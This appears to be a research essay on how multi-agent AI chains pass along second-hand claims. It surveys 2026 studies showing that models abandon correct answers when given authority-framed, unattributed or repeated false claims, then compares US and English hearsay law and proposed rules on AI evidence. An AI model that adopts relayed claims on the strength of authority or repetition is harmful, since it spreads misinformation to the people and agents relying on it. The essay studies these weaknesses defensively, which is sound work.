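| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", from numbered people | 57.4% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's B", from named peers | 66.8% |
| "The answer is B", from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when there was no speaker to conform to. Removing the attribution to numbered people made the models abandon about nine percentage points more of their correct answers, although this varied between models. So a handoff that shortens "one supplier says the factory will close" to "the factory will close" may also make the claim more persuasive to the next agent.

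Following the input sometimes helps. When the six lines gave the right answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their initial errors. But their confidence afterwards did not show whether they had switched to a right or a wrong answer. When they switched to a wrong answer, they gave it an average probability of 0.92, so an agent further along the chain would have seen no sign of hesitation.

These models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a similar weakness in much larger ones. They added a single note, "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was a wrong answer. Seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right without the note. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, so not every language model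 has this weakness.

Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note for five open models. In all five, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and "verified source" changed the most. Hedges are among the first things agents drop when they relay a text, so the receiving model may never see a hedge that it would have responded to.

### How much does rank matter?

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They followed each question with a line such as "A board-certified physician thinks the answer is B", varying the speaker across four levels of expertise. A wrong answer from a first-year medical student lowered the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 percentage points, while one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6. The model also became more confident when the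 physician misled it.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. This conclusion is less secure, because the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters without letting the models write out their reasoning. Some of the reasoning models scored close to chance even without an endorsement.

Another experiment, reported in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), found that models did not tend to conform more to a norm when it had stronger authority behind it. The eight models conformed 80% to 88% of the time, with backing that ranged from casual peer support to an executive order. Following a norm is different from accepting a fact, which may explain part of the disagreement. The format of the question also matters. When Hu and Qu hid the answer options, the expert panel's advantage over an unattributed claim shrank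 from 12.9 points to 2.1, but the unattributed claim remained just as persuasive.

### Do models discount second-hand claims?

Models usually give less weight to information when it is presented as something someone said, but not by much. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a situation, a conclusion and then one new piece of information. For instance, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced the same information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and compared how far the model's probability moved.

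Across 15 model set-ups, new information moved the estimates in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. Adding "Someone said that" to the information reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 set-ups, with no clear reduction in the other two. We can't tell from this whether the reduction was too small, because there is no human reference for these items and "someone" could be anybody.

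The way the discount arose is a better reason for concern. In several set-ups, "Someone said that" led the models to move in the wrong direction more often, whereas a sensible discount would shrink the effect of a weak report towards zero, not past it. Similarly, in Mammen and colleagues' detailed results, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by 12.7 points when a first-year medical student endorsed the correct answer, as though the student's support counted against that answer.

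Turkish offers another test because its verb endings can mark how a speaker came to know something. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026), people chose different endings depending on how trustworthy the source was, but the language models did not reproduce this pattern.

Models respond more sensibly when the prompt states how reliable the source is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) held the claim and source constant and varied the source's stated record, such as the share of earlier questions it had answered correctly. Models followed the claim more often as that share rose. They can evidently use information about a source's reliability, but they can't do so when a summary omits the source.

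### Two copies of one source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting claims about invented people, places and products. When each claim had a source, the models generally preferred those from government agencies, then newspapers, and lastly private individuals and social media users.

Repetition reversed this order. When the prompt contained the same social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favoured the social media version. The extra copy shifted their preference by about 30 percentage points on average, although it came from the same user. The number of copies affected the models' preference much more than the number of sources. Two different users with a table each produced a shift of about 34 points, but putting both users' names above a single table produced a shift of only about 6, and the models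 still favoured the government's table.

The editor in the factory chain was in this position, with the same sentence in two reports. If the software had merged the copies into one and listed both reports as containing it, the editor might have found the sentence less convincing. A later section uses probability to work out how much a second copy should count.

Repeating a claim does not always make it more persuasive, though. In a separate test, Hu and Qu found that one unattributed line led models to abandon 91.6% of their correct answers, compared with 74.7% for six identical lines. They suggest that a block of identical lines starts to look suspicious. The identical lines still had more effect than six differently named speakers, who led models to abandon 62.7%.

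Schuster and colleagues instructed models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. They reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% in one small model by training it further and prompting it about credibility.

### When agents can argue back

The agents in these experiments mostly had to accept or reject a fixed piece of text. Becker and colleagues let three agents debate for up to five turns after one, two or all of them had read a false passage. No agent tried to deceive the others. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote among three copies of the model that had read the same material but did not communicate.

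When one of the three agents had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The two agents that hadn't read the passage could have outvoted the third, but discussion gave the third a chance to persuade them. Debate helped when most agents were misinformed, by up to 24 points under voting. These figures come from the passages that misled models most reliably, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less damage.

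The false claim spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often and because of speaking order. Uninformed agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted another dissenter's. Others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first. In a simple relay chain, every agent hears only the last speaker.

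Becker and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points. It did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true.

### Learning whom to trust

An agent that can't check a claim might still know which of its peers are usually right. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five earlier rounds of answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. They then trained the models to answer new questions with the peers' help.

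To test whether the models had learned to trust the reliable peer, the researchers swapped the two peers for the final question. A model that relied on the peers' records should have done much worse. When the models could read the peers' reasoning, their accuracy changed by only about 5 points or less. Giving the records little weight may be reasonable in that case, because an agent that can follow an argument has less need to rely on its author's record. The records were more useful when the peers gave only their answers, but the swap still lowered accuracy by only 8 to 11 points in three of four cases.

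The models were much worse at resisting when both peers were wrong. One model's score on mathematics problems fell to 5.4%, from 73.0% with answers from one reliable peer. The same model, trained to work alone, scored 64.9%.

Zhou and colleagues split the task in two. The agent first sees only the history and writes an assessment of each peer. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers and its assessment, but not the history. This stops a convincing new answer from influencing its view of which peers are reliable. In a test with one honest peer and three deceptive ones, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on 90 questions from 84.4% to 97.8%.

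In the test, one peer was always right, which can't be guaranteed in a real chain. Learned trust can also be misplaced. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the reliable and unreliable peers after Gemini 3 Flash had made its assessment, its accuracy fell by more than 40%. A peer also helps only if it has knowledge the agent lacks. In a more natural test, where the strong peer was Gemini 3 Flash itself, the Gemini models gained little.

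Also, an agent's good record may not apply to a claim it relays, because the claim may have started somewhere else. The analyst in the factory chain could have been right about every previous closure because it had official notices. Its record would then make the next agent more willing to believe the supplier's guess, although that record is not evidence that the supplier is reliable.

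## What does the hearsay rule require of second-hand statements?

A witness may accurately repeat what someone else said, but that accuracy is not evidence that the statement was true. American federal courts exclude such second-hand statements unless an exception applies, while English civil courts admit them and then decide how much weight to give them.

### The same words for two purposes

The Federal Rules of Evidence determine what American federal courts may consider as proof. Under Rule 801, a statement is hearsay if the declarant, the person who made it, did not make it while testifying at the current hearing, and a party now offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted" (official text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, including amendments up to December 2024). A statement can be spoken, written or a gesture, such as pointing at a suspect in a line-up, if the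 person meant it as an assertion. The definition mentions only persons, so whether a machine can be a declarant is a separate question.

The second condition depends on why a party wants the statement in evidence. Suppose the manufacturer cancels its orders after reading about the closure, the factory stays open, and its owner sues for breach of contract. If the manufacturer offers the trade newsletter to prove that the factory was about to close, the sentence about the closure is hearsay, because it helps the manufacturer only if the supplier was right. If the manufacturer offers it to show that the purchasing manager acted on a published report, not on a whim, the sentence isn't hearsay, because reading it could explain the decision even if the supplier made it up.

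The Advisory Committee that drafted the rules cites a similar dispute, between General Motors and a car dealer, Emich Motors, in its notes, which appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence, Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). The dealer argued that it had lost its franchise for refusing to finance sales through an affiliated finance company. Customers' letters of complaint were not hearsay when used to show another reason for the cancellation, since complaints could prompt a cancellation whether or not they were fair.

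Rule 801 also excludes an opposing party's own statements from the definition of hearsay. If the factory's owner had told a friend that the factory would close in March, the manufacturer could use the remark against the owner. The committee attributed this exclusion to the adversary system, in which each side answers for its own words, rather than to any guarantee of reliability. So the definition partly reflects fairness between opponents, which has little to do with how likely a claim is to be true.

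### Three kinds of error and three safeguards

According to the Advisory Committee, the value of testimony depends on the witness's perception, memory and narration. A bystander who tells a friend that a truck went through a red light might have looked at the wrong set of lights, might have misremembered what happened, or might have said "it was red" and meant the truck. Some writers add sincerity as a fourth factor, because the bystander might be lying. The committee thought sincerity was only an aspect of the other three, although someone can lie without any failure of perception, memory or narration.

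If the friend then testifies, the same errors can happen again, since the friend may have misheard, misremembered or misquoted the bystander. The friend is in court to answer questions about these errors, but nobody there can answer questions about the bystander's own.

Ideally, a witness testifies under oath, in the presence of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination, which is questioning by the opposing side. The committee called the oath perhaps less effective than in earlier times, and pointed out that only one of the many traditional exceptions to the hearsay rule, the one for testimony from an earlier proceeding, had required an oath. In April the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered an amendment to Rule 801, effective December 1, 2026, that further reduces the oath's role. Under the amendment, if a witness's testimony contradicts something they said before, the earlier statement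 can count as proof of what it asserts even if the witness did not make it under penalty of perjury. The witness still has to be in court and open to cross-examination about it.

As for presence, the committee wrote that courts have traditionally believed a witness's manner gives valuable clues. It also expected the solemnity of a courtroom to impress witnesses, and thought people might be less willing to lie about someone sitting in front of them.

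The main reason for requiring the original speaker to testify is that they can then be cross-examined. The committee quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but it added that not everyone would agree, and described the effectiveness of cross-examination as a "belief, or perhaps hope". If the supplier came to court, the owner's lawyer could ask what the supplier had actually seen, whether its orders from the factory had fallen, and whether the factory owed it money. The answers might destroy the claim or strengthen it.

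Hearsay is therefore untested, but not necessarily bad, evidence. In the committee's view, its power to prove something differs from other testimony's only because the court lacks those three aids to judging whether to believe it.

### What the drafters thought was wrong with the rule

The Advisory Committee wrote that nobody advocates excluding every statement that lacks the three safeguards. Some hearsay is better than much live testimony, and imperfect evidence may be the only evidence available. The common law settled on a general ban with many exceptions. The committee listed criticisms that this scheme is bulky and complex, does not realistically separate good hearsay from bad, and holds back the growth of the law.

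One alternative was to abolish the ban on hearsay. When a declarant could not come to court, however, the committee was unwilling to admit their words without some particular assurance that the words were credible. It also noted that the Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them, so abolition would have left civil and criminal trials with very different rules.

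Another proposal was to let judges weigh each piece of hearsay individually. The other side would get advance notice, and the judge could comment on the hearsay's value. The committee acknowledged that the proposal had impressive support, but rejected it because it would give judges too much discretion. The committee also thought that lawyers would find it harder to predict rulings and prepare for trial, and that pretrial procedures were already too complicated. These objections concern how trials run, not whether judges would end up believing more false statements, so they don't answer the complaint that the ban sorts hearsay badly.

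The committee therefore kept the ban and revised the exceptions. Most of them rest on circumstances that make a particular kind of error less likely, and they can leave other errors untouched:

| Exception | Reason to trust the statement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an event during or just after it | The declarant had little time to invent a story | The declarant may not have seen clearly |
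| Remark made under the stress of a startling event | Excitement suppresses the reflection that lying requires | Excitement also makes people observe less accurately |
| Statement made for medical treatment | Patients have a strong motive to tell the truth | A patient may be wrong about the cause of an injury |
| Witness's own record, made while the memory was fresh | The record predates the forgetting | The record may preserve a mistaken first impression |
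| Statement against the declarant's own interest | People seldom expose themselves to loss or liability unless they believe what they are saying | A sincere belief can be false |

Critics had raised the objection about excited witnesses as early as 1928. The committee mentioned it but kept the exception because so many courts had accepted it.

### Did the declarant know?

Rule 602 allows witnesses to testify about a matter only if there is enough evidence that they have personal knowledge of it. The hearsay exceptions do not remove this requirement, because the Advisory Committee regarded the person who made the original statement (the declarant) as a witness too. A passer-by's shout that a truck has jumped the lights is therefore admissible under an exception only if the passer-by saw the truck do it, rather than just hearing somebody else shout about it.

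The statement itself or the circumstances may show that the declarant was in a position to know. But the committee found that when nobody can identify the declarant, courts hesitated to accept the statement alone as proof that the person had seen anything.

This would be a serious problem for the manufacturer. Nobody can perceive a closure that has not happened yet, and the newsletter gives no grounds for expecting one, so a court could not tell whether the supplier had noticed something at the factory or had heard the rumour from another supplier.

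The law does not always require first-hand knowledge. Under Rule 804, a statement about the declarant's own birth can be admissible if the declarant is unavailable, even though the declarant could not have remembered the birth. An opposing party's own statement also need not be based on first-hand knowledge.

### A duty at every step

Several people contribute to an ordinary business record. A warehouse worker counts a delivery, a clerk enters the number, and an accountant copies it into the monthly accounts. Strictly applied, the hearsay rule would require all three to appear in court. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), Judge Hubbs of New York's highest court described how the state had dealt with this problem. From 1815, a shopkeeper could use an account book to prove a debt only under certain conditions, including that the shop had no clerk. This suited small shops but not large companies, and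 in 1928 New York passed a law admitting records made in the regular course of business.

The case tested how far the new law went. A motorcyclist had died in a collision with a truck, and the defendants wanted to use a police officer's accident report as evidence. The officer had arrived afterwards and written down what people at the scene said. Under the new law, a record-maker's lack of personal knowledge could affect only a record's weight, not its admissibility, which seemed to cover the officer's situation exactly.

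The court still upheld the exclusion of the report. The people at the scene had no duty to tell the officer anything, and it was unclear whether they had seen the collision themselves or were repeating what others had told them. Hubbs reasoned that the commercial world relies on business records because everyone who contributes information does so as part of their job.

The Advisory Committee adopted the same principle for the federal rules. It wrote that "an essential link is broken" when the person supplying the information is not acting in the regular course of business, and that recording the information scrupulously afterwards does not help. For example, if a bystander is mistaken, an officer who copies the statement accurately also copies the mistake.

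Rule 803(6) now admits a business record on five conditions:

- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
- The organisation kept it in the course of a regular activity.
- Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
- A qualified witness or a written certification shows that all this is true.
- The opponent does not show that the source of the information, or the way the record came about, makes it untrustworthy.

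The wording of the last condition dates from 2014. The earlier version required that nothing indicate a lack of trustworthiness, but did not specify which side had the burden of proof.

A duty makes a record more reliable partly because someone is likely to notice when the record is wrong. The committee listed several possible reasons for trusting business records: systematic checking, habits of precision, the employee's duty to be accurate, and the fact that businesses act on the records themselves. If the warehouse worker miscounts a delivery, the company will probably find out when the shelf is empty, but a bystander who gives the police a false account may never hear about it again.

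But people with a duty to report do not always have a motive to be accurate. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), which the committee discusses, a railroad wanted to use an accident report by the train's engineer, who had since died. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the report because it was made to help with litigation, not with running a railroad. A lower court had described the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". A dissenting judge replied that a court could use the same reasoning to exclude almost any grocer's account book, since grocers also benefit from their own records. The committee concluded that no wording could settle every case, and left judges the power to exclude untrustworthy records.

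New York courts still apply the rule in *Johnson v. Lutz* to police accident reports. According to the New York Appellate Digest, such a report can be a business record of what the officer personally observed, or of what someone with a business duty told the officer. An officer's measurements of skid marks may therefore be admissible even when a bystander's account of the crash in the same report is not.

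### A hospital record, link by link

A statement that contains another person's statement is multiple hearsay, which Rule 805 calls "hearsay within hearsay" and admits if each part fits an exception. Under the committee comment to Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay*, each step in the statement's transmission must meet this test.

Hospital records are the usual example. Suppose a nurse writes this about a man with a broken leg: "Aged 62, according to wife. Says a car hit him. Says the driver ran a red light. Says a passer-by told him the driver was on the phone."

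The first thing to settle is the nurse's own statement, because the nurse is not in court. Writing notes is part of the nurse's job, so the entry qualifies as a business record. As the comment to Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805* explains, this gets the notes in only as proof of the words that the nurse heard. Whether those words were true depends on the people who said them:

| Words in the record | Statements before the nurse's entry | Do they fit an exception? |
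|---|---|---|
| Aged 62 | Wife to nurse | Yes, as family history if she is unavailable, or as information for treatment |
| A car hit him | Patient to nurse | Yes, because the general cause of an injury matters for treatment |
| The driver ran a red light | Patient to nurse | Not as a medical statement, because fault does not affect treatment |
| The driver was on the phone | Passer-by to patient, then patient to nurse | Not without an exception for each of the two |

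The example of the wife's information about age and the distinction between the car and the red light both come from the Advisory Committee. The patient told the same nurse about the car and the red light in the same minute, and the nurse recorded both statements with equal care. They are treated differently because a patient has a motive to tell a hospital the truth about what caused the injury, but not about who was to blame.

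The last two entries might be admissible under other exceptions. If the passer-by shouted about the phone while still in shock from the collision, that remark could qualify as an excited utterance. The patient's later report of it to the nurse would still need a separate exception, and the one for statements made for medical treatment would not cover it, because the driver's phone had no bearing on treating the broken leg.

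A judge can apply Rule 805 only if the record shows the source of each statement. If the nurse had written "Driver ran red light, was on phone", a judge could not have told that one claim came from the patient and the other from a stranger. This was part of the problem with the police report in *Johnson v. Lutz*, which merged whatever the people at the scene had seen with whatever they had heard.

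Rule 805 does not limit the number of links. A chain of five statements is admissible as long as all five qualify. But the rule governs only whether the evidence is admitted. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides how much to believe, and may believe a five-link chain less readily than a single statement.

The newsletter's claim would probably be inadmissible because of its first link. The supplier had no business duty to talk to a journalist, and a guess about someone else's factory fits none of the other exceptions in the table. Printed newspapers and periodicals need no further proof that they are genuine, but that would establish only that the newsletter published the sentence. Careful copying by everyone after the supplier would not make the claim any more admissible.

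### Challenging someone who isn't there

When a court admits hearsay, Rule 806 lets the opponent attack the absent declarant's credibility with any evidence that would have been admissible had the declarant testified, such as evidence of a motive to lie or a contradictory statement. Witnesses normally get a chance to explain a contradiction, but Rule 806 doesn't require one for the declarant. The Advisory Committee reasoned that the contradictory statement may come after the hearsay, when it is usually too late to ask the declarant about it. The opponent can also call the declarant and question them as if on cross-examination.

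These rights are of little use if nobody knows who the declarant is. The factory's owner cannot show that "a supplier who asked not to be named" had a grudge, or had said the opposite to somebody else a week later.

Rule 807, the residual exception, allows some reliable hearsay that fits none of the listed exceptions. The statement must have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and since 2019 the rule has required judges to consider any evidence that corroborates it. The statement must also prove the point better than any other evidence the party could get through reasonable efforts. The party must normally give the other side written notice before the trial, including the substance of the statement and the declarant's name.

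The manufacturer could hardly meet these conditions. It has no name to give and no corroboration. With reasonable effort, it could have asked for the factory's order books or questioned its managers. The House of Representatives originally removed a broad provision of this kind from the rules because it would create too much uncertainty, and the notice requirement was part of the compromise that restored it.

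### When an expert becomes a mouthpiece

A doctor who testifies about an injury has usually relied on a radiologist's report, a nurse's notes and the patient's own account. Rule 703 permits experts to base an opinion on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on it, since experts have no practical alternative. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), Justice Samuel Alito quoted Wigmore's remark that no professional can personally observe more than a minute fraction of the data they work with. Alito also mentioned an 1807 English case in which ship surveyors gave opinions on whether a ship they had never seen was seaworthy.

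Under Rule 703, the doctor may give an opinion based on an otherwise inadmissible report. But the side that called the doctor may disclose the report to the jury only if its value in helping them evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. The opposing side can bring the report out in cross-examination. Without some limit, a party could get any inadmissible document before a jury by having an expert simply read it aloud, which would make the expert a conduit for hearsay.

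*Smith v. Arizona* concerned an expert who came very close to this. Police had found what looked like drugs in a shed and charged Jason Smith. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested the items and wrote notes and a report, but left the laboratory before the trial. Three weeks before it began, prosecutors replaced her with another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who had no connection to the case. They told the court that Longoni would give an independent opinion and that they expected it to match Rast's.

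Longoni read Rast's records and described in court the tests and the precautions against contamination that they recorded. He then gave his "independent opinion" that the items were marijuana, methamphetamine and cannabis. Arizona's appeal court allowed this, reasoning that Rast's statements only showed the basis for Longoni's opinion and so were not admitted to prove that they were true.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that when a statement supports an expert's opinion only if it is true, the prosecution is offering it for its truth. If Rast had made up the tests, Longoni's opinion would have been worthless. Longoni "effectively became Rast's mouthpiece" by relaying what Rast had written, and Smith had no chance to question Rast, who did the work.

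Kagan contrasted this with a case in which a statement really was useful regardless of its truth. A murder suspect named Street claimed that a sheriff had read him an accomplice's confession and forced him to repeat it. Prosecutors produced the accomplice's confession to show that it differed from Street's, and this comparison was useful whether or not the accomplice had told the truth.

Longoni could still have described from his own knowledge how the laboratory normally tested drugs, or explained what would follow if certain test results were correct, leaving prosecutors to prove the results separately. The decision interprets defendants' constitutional right to confront witnesses in criminal trials, which covers only "testimonial" statements, broadly those made with a future prosecution in mind. The justices left it to the Arizona court to decide whether Rast's records were testimonial,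 so they did not finally rule that Longoni's evidence had violated Smith's rights.

Seven of the nine justices joined the central reasoning. Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed only with the result. He argued that jurors can use background material to judge an expert's opinion without taking it as true, and that judges routinely instruct them to use evidence for only one purpose. He also feared a return to the old practice of asking experts long hypothetical questions, one of which ran to 83 typed pages. But he thought Longoni had gone too far by stating as fact that Rast had carried out certain tests and followed the laboratory's procedures.

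Alito's argument has some force for an expert who combines many sources and adds a judgement that none of them contains, but it is hard to apply to Longoni, whose opinion rested only on Rast's records and reached the same conclusions. A juror therefore could not have assessed Longoni's opinion without deciding whether to believe Rast.

### The English alternative

England chose an approach much like the one the American drafters had rejected. Under section 1 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995*, a court in a civil case may not exclude evidence on the ground that it is hearsay. This applies to "hearsay of whatever degree", so the court may not exclude a statement for having passed through a long chain of people either.

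The *Civil Evidence Act 1995* replaces exclusion with three safeguards. Under section 2 of the Act, a party that intends to use hearsay must give the other side whatever notice is reasonable and practicable, and further details on request. Section 3 provides for calling the person who made the statement for cross-examination. Section 4 deals with weight. It requires the court to consider any circumstances that reasonably bear on the reliability of the evidence, and section 4 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* lists six in particular. In the manufacturer's case, they might apply to the newsletter like this:

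| What the court may consider | The newsletter's sentence |
|---|---|
| Whether the party could reasonably have brought the original speaker to court | The manufacturer could at least have asked the newsletter to put it in touch with the supplier |
| Whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events | The supplier was predicting an event, so this says little |
| Whether the evidence involves multiple hearsay | Yes, since the journalist is reporting the supplier |
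| Whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent | Possibly, if the supplier was in a dispute with the factory |
| Whether the original statement was an edited account, or the speaker made it with someone else or for a particular purpose | Unknown, because the supplier's exact words are missing |
| Whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper evaluation of the evidence | Perhaps, if the manufacturer had the newsletter but produced only its own internal summary |

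The factor about editing refers to the original statement, so it would not obviously cover someone who shortened the supplier's words three steps later, although the general duty to consider reliability would. The Act also does not specify how much each factor should affect a statement's weight. For example, a judge should take account of multiple hearsay, but has to decide whether a second link reduces the weight by a tenth or almost entirely.

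The section 4 factors are also useful outside civil trials. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (2020) suggests that coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, may draw on them when an important piece of evidence is hearsay. It warns that false motives may taint some evidence so badly that giving it much weight would be dangerous.

An American judge would probably not let the jury see the newsletter as proof of the closure. An English judge would read it and might give it very little weight, but even that could matter if a former employee also testified that production had been falling. Weighing hearsay lets a court use weak evidence that it would otherwise exclude, but it relies on the judge to discount that evidence by about the right amount, and nothing else corrects the error if the judge trusts it too much. This is less of a worry in English civil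 cases than it would be in American ones, because a judge usually decides the English cases without a jury.

### Stricter rules for criminal cases

English criminal law is more cautious about chains of hearsay. The official notes to section 114 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* describe a robbery trial in which a woman testifies that the defendant told her he was outside the jeweller's at midday on Monday. His remark is hearsay if the prosecution uses it to prove where he was, but it is the only hearsay statement involved, and the woman is in court. If she had died and left a diary recording the conversation, the prosecution would need the diary, a second hearsay statement, to prove that he made the remark.

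Section 121 of the same Act, headed *Additional requirement for admissibility of multiple hearsay*, applies to the diary. Such evidence is admissible only in one of three situations:

- At least one of the two statements is admissible as a business document or as certain kinds of earlier statement by a witness.
- All the parties agree to admit it.
- The court is satisfied that the evidence is so valuable, considering how reliable the statements appear to be, that the interests of justice require its admission.

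The notes to section 121 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* reserve the last of these for exceptional circumstances. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary, *R v Kevin Scorah* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a judge deciding whether to admit multiple hearsay had to apply this more demanding test instead of the one in section 114.

Here the English rule, section 121, is stricter than Rule 805. The American committee gave the example of a dying person's statement that repeats another person's admission against that other person's interest. Rule 805 admits the whole statement because each part fits an exception. Section 121 would require something more, because it treats the extra link as a reason for caution in itself.

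For business documents, the English requirement resembles the one in *Johnson v. Lutz* but may be looser. HSE's *Exceptions to the hearsay rule*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that everyone who relayed the information must have received it in the course of business. An on-duty police officer who takes a bystander's account seems to meet that condition, even though the bystander had no duty to give one. A court can still exclude the document if its source or the way it was created makes its reliability doubtful.

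According to the Crown Prosecution Service, a party in an English criminal case must give written notice before using multiple hearsay, and the court can exclude hearsay evidence or stop the case if hearsay that seemed acceptable at first turns out to be unconvincing.

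## Do the reasons for the hearsay rule hold for AI agents?

Most of the reasons for distrusting hearsay apply to AI agents in some form, but the American hearsay rule mostly doesn't, because it covers only statements made by people.

### A chain without declarants

Rule 801 defines a declarant as the person who made the statement. According to a Pace University article on chatbots, courts therefore generally do not treat breathalyser readings, GPS data or security-system logs as hearsay.

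In July 2025 a federal court in Tennessee applied this reasoning to a system that used AI. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, a policyholder sued an insurer for refusing a claim, and the insurer relied on a wind report that combined storm models, AI, radar data and "real-world observations". According to Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the court held that the report contained raw machine-generated data, which by the consensus of the federal appeals courts cannot be hearsay, and cited a case about fax logs. But a fax log only records that a machine sent some pages, whereas the wind report contained conclusions drawn from several kinds of input. If any of the observations came from people, the report partly relayed their statements.

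Internet Cases argues that whether a chatbot's output counts as hearsay should depend on where the content came from. Output that a machine produces from its own rules or statistical patterns may fall outside the hearsay rule. But when somebody gives a chatbot a factual account to rewrite, the result is arguably still that person's statement. Otherwise a party could get an inadmissible letter into evidence by asking a chatbot to summarise it.

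On this view, the supplier's guess about the factory would still be hearsay after six agents had handled it. The agents would not count as extra links under Rule 805, the rule on hearsay within hearsay, because none of them is a person. A court would examine what the supplier told the journalist and what the newsletter printed, but it would have no hearsay test for the steps that turned "might" into "will". If six employees had done the same rewriting, each would have been a declarant.

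Another rule, 901(b)(9), could cover those steps. It lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that the process behind it "produces an accurate result". But *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that dealt with authentication under this rule, and the party offering the evidence had used it in only two of them. The standard of proof for authenticity is also low.

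### The stalled rule on AI evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, gives another reason why hearsay law probably doesn't apply. It writes that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is an odd argument, since courts exclude an absent supplier's words because nobody can cross-examine the supplier. It makes more sense as a practical point, because a court can't fix the problem by ordering the machine to testify.

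The committee decided to treat AI output like expert evidence. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the committee worried that a party could avoid this requirement by having a technician who knows nothing about the system press a button and read out the answer. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to machine output that a party offers without an expert.

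The committee voted 8–1 for publication in May 2025, with the Justice Department against, according to Proskauer. The next month the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committees, voted to seek public comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). Agenda papers from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) list two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the American Association for Justice feared that the rule would cover routine surveillance footage. The Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

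On May 7, 2026, the committee settled on a narrower draft that covers only AI, normally requires an expert, and requires the party to give notice. It then decided not to publish the draft until technology specialists had examined it. Proskauer attributes the delay to the Standing Committee's June meeting, but the official U.S. Courts (2026) report of that meeting lists Rule 707 only as a matter the advisory committee was still considering.

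The essay on Rule 901(b)(9) puts the earliest possible start date at December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggested that the wait might show whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule. The committee met again in Boston on October 15, and *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its opening panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

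Even as a draft, the rule is useful for thinking about chains of agents. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Although the committee set the hearsay rule aside, the note also suggests that an opponent might attack the output by pointing to earlier inconsistencies, and compares this to Rule 806, the hearsay provision on attacking an absent declarant's credibility.

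### Perception becomes retrieval

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth argued that some machine output, like testimony, is only as good as the credibility of its source. People's statements carry the risks of faulty perception, faulty memory, ambiguity and insincerity, and machines carry similar "black box dangers". Roth's examples included breath tests and DNA analysis. Agents that pass on claims differ from these machines, and the comparison with human testimony fits some of the dangers better than others.

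A bystander who looks at the wrong traffic light may honestly report the wrong signal. Something similar happens when an agent's search tool returns last year's newsletter, or when the agent takes a figure from the wrong row of a table. Everything the agent writes afterwards can be wrong even if it reports its input accurately.

But the bystander at least saw a truck, while the extractor in the factory chain received a sentence about a factory. Retrieving a document is more like hearing someone speak than seeing an event. Most agents would therefore fail the law's requirement of personal knowledge even when they found the right page. An agent that reads a temperature sensor is closer to an eyewitness.

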